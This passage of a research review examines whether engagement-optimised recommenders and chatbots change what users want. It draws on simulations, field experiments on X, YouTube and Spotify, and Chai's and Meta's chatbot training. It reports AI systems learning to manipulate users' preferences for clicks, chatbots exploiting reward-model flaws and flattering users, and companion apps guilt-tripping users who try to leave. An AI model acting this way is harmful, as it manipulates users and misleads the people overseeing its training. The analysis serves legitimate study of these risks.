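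They compared the learned strategy with a simple one that chose sources at random for the first ten articles, then used only the source with the most clicks. The simple strategy got about as many clicks, which they take as evidence that a recommender could do nearly as well without deliberately polarising people. But about three of the ten random articles would come from the opposing side. With the 10% increase assumed above, those three would raise the strong-left user's click rate from 40% to over 53%, so the comparison does not show how many clicks a recommender could get without changing users' preferences.

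Known remedies for reward tampering, in which a system interferes with how its own reward is calculated, do not solve the problem. Here the reward for a click stays the same while the user's preferences change. Several remedies also require that the system's observations reveal nothing about the hidden quantity it might tamper with. A recommender cannot meet that condition because it has to learn about users' tastes from their clicks.

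Companies could also shift opinions on purpose. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, trained simulated recommenders with rewards for moving users' political beliefs. Sparr presents this as a warning about future uses and does not claim that it happens now.

### High engagement with little discovery

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, prove that a recommender may need to learn almost nothing about its users if their tastes move towards whatever they like. In the notation used above, each recommendation changes a user's taste as follows:

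new u = u + η (u · x) x, rescaled to length 1

The user's taste turns towards an item they like, for which u · x is positive, and away from one they dislike. This pattern is called biased assimilation, and η sets its strength.

If the recommender shows the same item every time, the formula implies that each showing divides the tangent of the angle between taste and item by 1 + η. With η at 0.1 and an item that starts 80° from the user's taste, engagement is initially 0.17. After 20 showings the angle is 40° and engagement is 0.76, and after 40 showings the angle is 7° and engagement is 0.99. An item that started 100° away would have pushed the user's taste away from it. The recommender therefore only needs to find an item that the user likes slightly, which it can do with a short trial.

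Choosing a better first item reduces the engagement lost early on, but the total shortfall compared with a perfect match stays below a fixed limit however long the recommender runs. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that these dynamics favour policies that "learn very little about user preferences" and change them instead. If so, nearly perfect engagement would not be evidence that the system had discovered what users originally wanted.

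One consequence is called mode collapse. If the recommender gives each user the available item closest to their preferences, users with similar preferences converge on the same item and lose the differences between them. Different groups can converge on different items, so the population need not split into two camps.

The same paper works out how a feed could keep tastes as they were. Always showing the best available match fails unless the match is perfect, because the user gradually turns towards it. Instead, the recommender can choose randomly among items on different sides of the user's taste, so that their pulls cancel out. For someone midway between two kinds of video that are 60° apart, an equal mix works. In general, the recommender chooses item probabilities aᵢ so that the user's original taste is the dominant eigenvector of

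Σ = a₁x₁x₁ᵀ + a₂x₂x₂ᵀ + …

The matrix Σ describes the average pull of the feed, and its dominant eigenvector is the direction in which that pull is strongest. The proof assumes that users become less impressionable over time and that the catalogue has suitable items around each user's taste. The platform must also know each user's initial taste. In principle, it can infer this from reactions to varied recommendations, even though those recommendations slightly change the user's taste. Dean and Morgenstern leave to future work a method for handling noisy reactions.

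### Are the effects written into the simulations?

These researchers programmed their simulated users' preferences to shift, and different rules would have given different results. If a feed shows a left-wing user only left-wing articles that they like, the user's taste stays the same in Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation but moves steadily closer to those articles under Dean and Morgenstern's rule. If people instead got bored with repetition, as some evidence suggests, showing one item forever would be a poor strategy.

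The researchers largely accept this. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that this will not be true of all real settings. Evans and Kasirzadeh describe their model of polarisation as greatly simplified. They wanted to find out whether a recommender would exploit such an effect if it existed.

This is a good defence of a limited claim. Evans and Kasirzadeh programmed the effect of opposing articles, but not the sequence of testing a user, provoking them and then satisfying them. Their work is evidence that training for long-term clicks can discover how to gain clicks by influencing users, without anyone programming the method. Experiments on real feeds would need to test whether real people can be influenced in such ways and whether a platform could profit from it.

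The choice of algorithm also limits the claim. Evans and Kasirzadeh used a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, but the neural-network versions used in industry might settle on a safe policy even when tampering would earn more reward. Their simulated users also stayed for all 30 articles, however annoying the feed became. On a real platform, a recommender that spent a quarter of a session on unwelcome content might lose the user before it could benefit from the shift in preferences.

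A simulation that starts from real data still needs such assumptions. Barlacchi and colleagues started theirs from real records, but they made users' independent choices depend partly on past consumption. A user who accepted a recommendation could therefore become more likely to choose the same item unprompted later. The researchers did not model a change in taste, but this rule has much the same effect as one.

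The results also show that comparing two groups at a single point in time can miss a change that affects both. Consumption became less varied over time both among users who accepted more recommendations and among those who accepted fewer. At the end of the simulation, however, the first group could appear to have more varied consumption than the second, which on its own would suggest that recommenders broaden people's tastes.

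### Which changes are bad?

A company that could perfectly forecast preference shifts would still have to decide which ones to avoid. In the 2022 simulation, users drifted from around 130° towards 80° even under the random recommender, so it was not neutral. Ashton and Franklin find penalising the wrong kind of shift promising, but object to using random slates to define which shifts are natural. Their deeper objection is that such measures ignore meta-preferences, or what users want to like. For example, a penalty for departing from natural shifts could hold back someone who hopes to develop a taste for classical music.

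Meta-preferences can conflict with ordinary preferences, as when a person enjoys a film but wishes they didn't, or dislikes exercise but wishes they liked it. People may also care about what caused a change in their preferences. Someone might be happy to acquire a taste through their own reading but object if a company engineered the same change.

Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that a recommender could request consent before showing something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred, so that someone whose clicks suggest a love of 1970s musicals could say this was a passing phase. Requesting consent would require a forecast of how the recommendation would affect the user, so the proposal depends on models like the one Carroll and colleagues tried to learn. A recommender might also gain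 consent by changing people's meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this risk, though they regard meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary ones.

### Choosing whose preferences count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that it is unclear what a system should maximise, even if it knows exactly how a person's preferences will develop. In their model, a person's cognitive state determines how they rate each of the system's actions, and those actions can change the state.

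In the main example, a system can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates further exposure at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after two steps and positive from the third. The paper argues that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks implicitly do the same kind of sum.

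The table lists the eight objectives that the paper compares.

| Which preferences judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Those the person had at the start | Can prevent legitimate changes of mind |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
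| Current ones, provided the system does not alter how they develop | May allow little except inaction |
| Current ones, counting only the immediate step | Can still favour harmful influence, such as clickbait |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Requires the designers to decide which set is correct |
| All sets the person could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

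Sticking to someone's initial preferences can also lead to harmful influence, even though it might seem the safest choice. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that always followed his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would rate every later step at −10.

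The fourth objective resembles the natural-shift standard from the 2022 paper. Three of that paper's four authors also worked on this one, and they now point out that the objective can still lead to undesirable influence. The would-be poet would keep his ambition if the system did nothing, so his natural preferences also favour pushing him into a life he would hate.

Making a system more short-sighted rules out strategies that take many steps and makes influence less worthwhile if the benefits come late. But it also makes the system ignore delayed costs. Clickbait earns a click now and erodes the user's trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues (2024) also prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that adds up current ratings will always have an incentive to influence the person if it looks far enough ahead and the influence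 raises their long-run average rating.

We cannot tell from the ratings alone whether an influence is good. Suppose the system introduces Bob to opera instead, which he hates at first and then loves. The ratings could be the same as in the conspiracy example, yet many people would welcome the change. The eighth objective is meant to avoid judging which influences are good by allowing only influence that every version of Bob prefers to inaction, but that would rule out the opera along with the conspiracy theories.

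In the 2024 model, Bob can rate the system's actions but not the change from one version of himself to another. The paper suggests that adding ratings of these changes would bring meta-preferences into the mathematics and help capture which influences are legitimate. The designers would still have to decide whether to ask Bob before or after a change, since his answers might differ.

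## Experiments on whether real feeds change what people want

Researchers can randomly assign real people to different feeds and compare the results, although they cannot look up those people's preferences as they can a simulated user's. They can measure what people see, click and believe, and what they keep choosing after the feed changes back.

Suppose a feed shows someone 20 woodworking videos a week and they watch half of them. If the feed starts showing 40 and their taste stays the same, they will watch 20. If it later goes back to showing 20 and they watch 14, their taste for woodworking videos has probably grown. The fourth outcome, what people watch after the feed changes back, is therefore the best evidence of preference shaping, but few experiments measure it.

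### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks that summer. Before the experiment, 76% of them had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

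Some participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological one, while political activists supplied 27% and 22% respectively. The algorithm also raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% and of liberal posts from 32% to 33%.

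The table shows what participants did and believed at the end.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Chronological to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Algorithmic to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thought the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
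| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

All the differences between the first two groups are statistically significant, but none between the last two are. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Switching it off had almost no effect, although three times as many people took part in that comparison. Neither switch changed people's party loyalties or affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party).

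The researchers attribute this result to the algorithm changing which accounts people followed. They compared what participants' chronological feeds contained, or would have contained, at the end of the study. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had stayed. This estimate comes from the small group who ran the extension again. If the estimate is right, much of the algorithm's influence would remain after people switched it off, because their feeds would still show the accounts it had led them to follow.

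This is close to the fourth outcome, but a single follow keeps affecting the feed until the user reverses it. Someone who followed an activist in the second week may still want those posts in the seventh, or may not have bothered to unfollow. The experiment also did not switch anyone back to the chronological feed after the seven weeks to see what they would choose.

The two starting groups may also have differed in ways that made one easier to influence. Users of the chronological feed were older and better educated, and used X more often. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

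### Why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found nothing

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. These users spent less time on both platforms and the political content of their feeds changed substantially, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Companion studies of reshared posts and like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes.

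The main experiment found no political effect from switching off the algorithm for people who were already using it, and Gauthier and colleagues found the same on X. But the algorithm could have changed people's opinions or the accounts they followed years earlier, and a few months without it might not undo that. When people stop using a platform altogether, they also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow, and an experiment that had people do this on Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation.

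### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed one kind of content in X's algorithmic feed. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model, which scored each political post on eight factors, such as partisan animosity and support for political violence. The software classified a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

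The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with the first three as a baseline, and 1,256 people completed it. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91%. In the other, it added about 11 hostile posts a day, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had a control group with an unchanged feed.

Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The day after the study ended, those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Surveys inside the feed found that people felt less angry and sad when they saw fewer hostile posts, and angrier and sadder when they saw more, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers did not test whether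 the change in warmth lasted beyond the day after the study. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre Spain warned that a heated election and feeds already full of politics may have made the effects unusually large.

Changing the feed did not significantly affect how long people spent on X or how often they liked or reposted. But the experiment was too small to rule out effects that would matter to a company. For example, people shown extra hostile posts liked 5.46% of posts, compared with 4.48% in the control group. If real, that would be a very large gain by industry standards.

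### A choice of slanted videos

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface to test the common fears that YouTube's recommendations create filter bubbles, in which people mostly see views they already hold, and rabbit holes, in which the videos become steadily more extreme. The four experiments had 8,883 participants in total and used real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

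In the three filter-bubble experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each from a set of four recommendations. Half of the participants saw two recommendations that agreed with the video they had just watched and two that opposed it, while the other half saw three that agreed and one that opposed it. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

With slanted recommendations, the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices was 6 percentage points higher than with balanced ones, and the share among conservatives' choices was 12 points lower. But the slant would have moved the share by about 12 points even if participants had picked at random. Their choices therefore changed no more than the options did, as we would expect if their tastes stayed the same.

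The results for political moderates support the same conclusion. The researchers randomly assigned them a liberal or a conservative opening video. With slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video later chose far fewer liberal ones. With balanced recommendations, the opening video had no detectable effect on what they chose next.

Slanted recommendations also had little effect on opinions. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most effects were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. In the rabbit-hole experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage. Their views changed no more when the videos grew more extreme than when the level of extremity stayed constant.

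These experiments are good evidence against rapid mass radicalisation by such recommendations. They provide much less evidence about the effects of long exposure to a real feed, because the copy of YouTube did not learn from each viewer's history and nobody used it for more than one session.

### Tastes in podcasts and music

Political attitudes are only a rough guide to what people want to watch or listen to. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) studied entertainment instead, using 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, the app showed them a shelf of ten podcasts to try. One group saw the most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country, and the other saw personalised suggestions based on the music they had played.

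Personalising recommendations increased podcast streams by 28.9%. It also made the average listener's choice of podcast categories 11.5% less varied and made listeners more different from one another. The 11.5% figure covers only people who played at least one podcast, and personalisation affected who did, so the drop may partly reflect a difference in who was compared. But variety also fell in a separate estimate for people who would have played a podcast with or without personalisation.

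Streams that began outside the app's home page, which the experiment did not change, rose by 10.5% and became slightly less varied. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations may affect preferences. A simpler explanation is that people found a podcast they liked and returned to it through their library. The recommendation shelf disappeared once someone had played or followed any podcast, so later listening had to start elsewhere. Listeners may already have liked such podcasts, in which case this was preference discovery.

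*Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022) measured taste again four weeks after the recommendations had stopped. The researchers recruited 110 people in southern Europe who rarely listened to electronic music and sent them a three-minute mix every weekday for four weeks. One group heard a different style each day, and the other heard only trance. The researchers asked how often participants would be willing to listen to an hour of electronic music and scored the answers from 0 (not even monthly) to 5 (daily).

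The share of people scoring at least 3 rose from 73% to 86% in the varied group and from 76% to 82% in the trance group. Based on the group sizes, the number scoring below 3 fell from 12 to 6 in the varied group and from 12 to 8 in the trance group. Some people had also dropped out, and the study had no control group that heard no electronic music, so this is weak evidence of a lasting change.

The study also distinguished liking from curiosity. The varied group tended to rate the music lower, though this difference could be due to chance. But its members were clearly more likely to open a playlist of the full tracks. A recommender trained on ratings might therefore have chosen trance for everyone, even though the varied mixes made people more curious.

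*Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior* (Liang and Willemsen, 2022) followed more than 300 Spotify users who each chose a genre to explore over six weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each user a first playlist that was either close to their existing tastes or typical of the genre. The first playlist affected how personalised users made their next one, but the effect faded in later sessions.

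Participants' most-played tracks on Spotify moved somewhat closer to their chosen genre during the six weeks. But everyone used the exploration tool, so there was no comparison group, and participants had chosen a genre they were willing to explore. The change may also partly reflect the tool's playlists, which they had saved to their Spotify accounts. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports that people adapt their behaviour to shape what a recommender shows them later, so listening records and likes may partly reflect those efforts rather than taste.

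### Why the results differ

Exposure in the political experiments ranged from 23 minutes to seven weeks, but longer exposure did not always have a larger effect. One week of re-ranking changed people's feelings about the opposing party, while seven weeks of X's own algorithm did not. The re-ranking targeted hostile posts directly and, in one experiment, removed nearly all of them. Switching between X's two feeds changed the share of conservative or liberal posts by only a few percentage points, and also changed many other things.

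Party loyalties are also harder to change than opinions on current events. Most people have supported or disliked a party for years, but in 2023 they may have had no firm view of a recent criminal investigation. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is one reason why only the opinions on current events changed.

People's prior experience also matters. The Spotify podcast experiment selected people with no podcast history on the service, so there was plenty to discover, whereas most participants in the political experiments on existing platforms had used them for some time. Effects can also outlast their cause. In one case, a sleep reminder was followed by weeks of extra late-night viewing. An experiment that removes a cause from experienced users may therefore find no effect, even if adding the same cause would change new users.

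### Influence without intent

A feed can change people without being optimised to change them. X's 2023 ranking score, for example, did not reward making a user more conservative. The algorithm may have promoted activists because their posts got many reactions, and people may then have followed them and adopted some of their views. The platform owner's preferences could also have affected the ranking. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

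Switching the algorithm on also increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but this does not show that the change in opinions contributed to the increase, since more entertaining posts could explain it. X might still have selected versions of the algorithm that changed users if it chose between them by A/B test. The experiment did not test this, because it compared the algorithm only with a chronological feed.

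In the other experiments, Piccardi and colleagues decided in advance which posts to move, and Liu and colleagues decided in advance how slanted the recommendations would be. Spotify's model optimised for podcast listening, but it made its suggestions before the test and never updated them, so it could not have led anyone step by step towards a new taste. Simulated recommenders have learned to do this, but none of these experiments tests whether a deployed one has.

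### An experiment that could show it

A platform could randomly assign its users to a myopic policy or a long-horizon one, trained on the same logs and choosing from the same content. If the long-horizon policy changed tastes more, that would be suggestive but not conclusive, because optimising for later engagement also encourages exploration. The policy might introduce people to more subjects and change their tastes as a side effect.

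A third group would help separate the two explanations. Its policy would also be trained for long-term engagement, but on a model of users whose tastes never change. This policy could still gain from learning what people like, but not from changing it. Farquhar and colleagues used a similar idea to remove the incentive to change users' tastes from simulated learners. If the ordinary long-horizon policy changed tastes more than this one, it would probably be because its training had rewarded the change. The user model would need to be accurate, since a poor one could make the two policies differ for other reasons.

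Researchers would need to measure tastes outside the platform, before the test and again months after everyone had returned to the same feed. For example, they could offer each person the same choice of free magazines or films. Measuring tastes this way would keep followed accounts and saved playlists from being mistaken for tastes, and would give people less reason to choose with the algorithm in mind. The recommendations would provide further evidence, because a policy aimed at changing tastes should sometimes show people things that lower engagement now and raise it later only if their tastes change.

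The main obstacle is sample size. A simple comparison needs about 1,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, the size found on X. The difference between two versions of an algorithm is probably smaller than that between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, each group would need about 17,000 people. Liu and colleagues recruited fewer than 9,000 people, with difficulty, for much shorter sessions, while Spotify's podcast test included over 850,000. In practice, a platform would have to run the experiment itself or give outside researchers access to its users and training system.

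## Chai and Meta chatbots trained to keep people talking

Chai Research and Meta have published tests of the effects of training their own chatbots for engagement. Both companies measured how much people used the chatbots, but not whether people's tastes changed. Their papers explain how a commercial chatbot learns what keeps people talking, and how far its behaviour can move from where it started.

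### Chai: picking the reply most likely to get an answer

On the Chai app, people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes an early attempt to make these chats longer. The researchers used GPT-J, an open language model that is tiny by today's standards. They had fine-tuned it on novels because fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue made its replies bland.

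The training data was a log of 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. For each of these replies, the log included how many more messages the user then sent and whether the user had pressed a button to get a different reply. The team turned these records into labels without paying anyone to rate replies. Under the simplest rule, a reply was labelled engaging if the user answered it and unengaging if the conversation ended there. The team then trained a second, much smaller language model to predict the label from the recent conversation and the reply, and used it as the reward model.

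The chatbot itself stayed the same. It drafted four replies to each user message, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the highest-scoring one. Engineers call this best-of-N sampling.

In A/B tests against the same chatbot without a reward model, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by over 30%. Retention here is the share of new users who chat on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. The two figures come from different tests. The table shows the retention test, which compared three reward models trained to predict different things.

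| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user answers | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that predicted only whether users would answer produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between 12.1% and 30.3% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 24.7% and 30.3% could be. Retention may have risen least with the answer-predicting model because some replies prompt an answer without pleasing the user, who then has less reason to come back.

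Using ten times as many training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while using a reward model ten times the size added about 5.

### What four drafts can reach

However accurate the reward model became, it could only choose among replies that the chatbot had drafted. Suppose that in a given situation the chatbot gives a certain reply once in 1,000 times, and that the reward model rates this reply above all others. The app will send it whenever it appears among the four drafts, which happens with probability

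1 − (1 − 0.001)⁴ ≈ 0.4%

A less favoured reply would do worse, so no such reply can exceed 0.4%. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) proves in general that best-of-N sampling makes no reply more than N times as likely as it was before.

Another measure covers the whole range of replies at once. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares how likely each reply is under the new policy and the old one, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the replies that the new policy sends. A value of 0 means that nothing has changed. For best-of-N sampling, researchers had long calculated it as

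log N − (N − 1)/N

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is an upper limit and that the true value can be much lower. With four drafts the limit is log 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The replies users see are then, on a geometric average, at most 1.9 times as likely as they were before selection. For a chatbot with only two possible replies, both equally likely, the true value with four drafts would be 0.46 nats. It could never pass 0.69, however many drafts the chatbot chose from, because at that point it would be sending the better reply every time.

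These limits apply to one reply at a time, so the effect can build up over a conversation. A particular sequence of ten replies can become up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as likely, although each reply must still be among the chatbot's own drafts.

Chai could have loosened the limit by drafting more replies. Going from 4 drafts to 16 lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but it quadrupled the cost of writing replies, and each extra second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%. The team stayed with four drafts. Irvine and colleagues proposed a "data fly-wheel" that would retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations, and Meta has since built one.

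### Meta's fifteen versions

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the language models behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, starting from its open model Llama 3.1. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight came after.

After the product's public launch, Meta repeated the same process for each version. Staff took conversations from recent traffic, removed those that raised privacy or safety problems, and selected a varied sample in which no character accounted for more than 3% of the conversations. Annotators read these conversations, or chatted with the characters themselves, and chose the more engaging of two replies. They also rewrote poor replies. Meta trained reward models on the annotators' choices.

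Next, language models drafted several replies to each prompt from recent traffic, and Meta fine-tuned the chatbot on the highest-scoring drafts. Meta then trained it further using reinforcement learning against the reward model. Finally, Meta compared the new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test on real users. Conversations with the new version supplied the data for the next round.

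Meta's A/B tests measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the share of periods in a week in which the average user engaged at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement among people who engaged at least once.

Seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, from different versions. A version could raise depth by driving away light users, but breadth would then fall. The most successful versions raised both. Version 14, for example, increased breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

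Some of these gains came from images rather than better conversation. Letting users request images raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9. In version 10 the chatbot could also send images unprompted, which helped raise breadth by another 2.1%. Each test lasted only a week, so some of the gains may reflect novelty.

### Annotators supplied the main reward

Meta did not train its chatbots directly to maximise breadth and depth. The main reward came from the annotators' choices. The reward model gives every reply a score r, and training adjusts the scores until this formula fits the choices as well as possible:

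P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

A reply that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time. The scores are only a rough guide to what people find engaging. In one experiment, Meta tested reward models on pairs of replies where three annotators all agreed. The models picked the winner about 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 67% for models without this training.

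Meta also used users' behaviour as an auxiliary signal, training models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with an emoji or write feedback. Only the predictions for continuing and for giving a thumbs-up were reliable enough to keep. Meta used them to help choose examples for fine-tuning but not in reinforcement learning, because a chatbot could too easily exploit their flaws. For instance, users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so a chatbot could have raised its score through flattery. OpenAI has also had this problem with ChatGPT. Users also tended not to reward clarifying questions, which led the thumbs-up model to favour long answers.

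Engagement still influenced the chatbots through A/B tests, which Meta used to choose training methods as well as to check finished versions. For example, it switched to a different reinforcement-learning algorithm after the new one produced 1.5% more breadth in a test. Meta's reinforcement learning was myopic, because it improved one reply at a time to a fixed conversation history, but the A/B tests formed an outer loop that could favour strategies that take days to increase engagement.

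### How repeated rounds extend the range

One round of best-of-N selection can make a reply at most N times as likely, but a second round starts from the new probability. Sessa and colleagues show that if a chatbot learns to imitate its own best-of-N output perfectly each round, M rounds have the same effect as one round with N^M drafts. The table shows the probability, after each round, of a reply that the original chatbot gives once in 1,000 times, assuming four drafts per round and a reward model that always ranks this reply first.

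| Rounds | Drafts needed for the same effect in one round | Probability of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 64 | 6.2% |
| 4 | 256 | 22.6% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 64.1% |

After five rounds, a reply that users would hardly ever have seen becomes the most common one. A reply that the original chatbot gave one time in a million would take ten rounds.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes the alternative of keeping best-of-N selection in the live product and training the chatbot to supply good drafts for it. Such a chatbot learns to mix its best replies with more varied ones, increasingly so as N grows. Engineers would then get a form of exploration without writing a rule for it, whereas the YouTube and Facebook recommenders have explicit exploration rules.

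Real training departs from the arithmetic in the table in both directions. A rare reply may never turn up among the drafts, in which case there is nothing to select. But training on one reply also makes similar replies more likely, including some that the chatbot has never drafted. (Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning can produce strategies that the base model lacks.)

Meta's process resembled these repeated rounds, but used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning instead of pure imitation. Reinforcement learning usually penalises a chatbot for moving away from a reference version. Sessa and colleagues prove that best-of-N sampling is equivalent to reinforcement learning with such a penalty and a particular reward, and that more drafts correspond to a weaker penalty. Meta's reference was an average of saved copies from different stages of training, so it moved along with the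 chatbot and held it back less than a fixed reference would have.

The chatbot that users talked to had 70 billion parameters, but Meta also fine-tuned it on some drafts from models with 405 billion and on annotators' rewrites. The chatbot could therefore learn from replies that it would rarely or never have written itself.

Each round also produced data on the behaviour that the previous round had made common. Meta needed this data because its reward models generalised poorly to new conversations. One reward model, trained on data up to November 2024, picked the reply annotators preferred in 55% of pairs from their live chats in the next batch, where random guessing would get 50%. A reward model whose training data included that batch got 67% right.

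The chatbot itself also benefited from recent conversations. Meta trained one copy on prompts from the latest version's traffic and another on prompts from older versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on the latest prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

Over the 15 versions, the share of the chatbot's replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share containing emojis more than tripled. On prompts from users, unnecessary refusals fell from over 20% of replies to under 5%. These are changes in how often the chatbot did things that Llama 3.1 could already do. Nie and colleagues do not report any conversational tactic that appeared only in later versions.

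### Version 12 and an overfitted reward model

Before releasing a version, Meta calculated its win rate, which is how often the reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's on the same prompts. Successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%. Version 12 scored 70.7% on prompts from user traffic, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal traffic. In the A/B test, its breadth was almost unchanged (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%.

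Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. The reward model scores some unfamiliar replies too highly, and reinforcement learning tends to find these replies because it searches for high scores. The chatbot is then learning the reward model's errors instead of what users like. Chai's method carried less of this risk because it chose each reply from four ordinary drafts by the unchanged chatbot.

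Emoji use was one visible symptom, rising sharply in versions 11 and 12. Meta changed its annotation guidelines and training data, and emojis became less frequent again. The reward model may not have been the only cause. In a separate experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so that they could not raise the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, apparently because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in its training conversations.

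After version 12, Meta set a ceiling of 65% for win rates, with 60% as the ideal. Meta based this rule on a few releases and one failure, so the exact number deserves little weight. The 27-point gap between the two win rates was arguably the clearer warning, since a real improvement should have shown up on both sets of prompts. Versions 13 to 15 stayed under the ceiling and increased engagement again.

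Fresh data reduces this kind of overfitting but may not eliminate it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training with a large reward model in place of human annotators. They trained much smaller reward models on its judgements and used these to train the chatbot. They could then check whether replies that scored highly on a small model also scored highly on the large one. Retraining the small models on the chatbot's latest replies brought the two models' scores closer together, especially when the researchers kept the data from all earlier rounds. With most methods, however, improvement slowed after three rounds, and every method left some overfitting after the fourth. Chatbots that continued from the previous round's version often failed to recover from early overfitting. Restarting from the original chatbot each round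 was safer but limited how far training could go.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user wants to stop talking, which neither Chai's paper nor Meta's examines. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 responses per app and checked each for tactics such as guilt, hints of something left unsaid, or role-played physical restraint.

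| App | Manipulative responses to a farewell |
|---|---|
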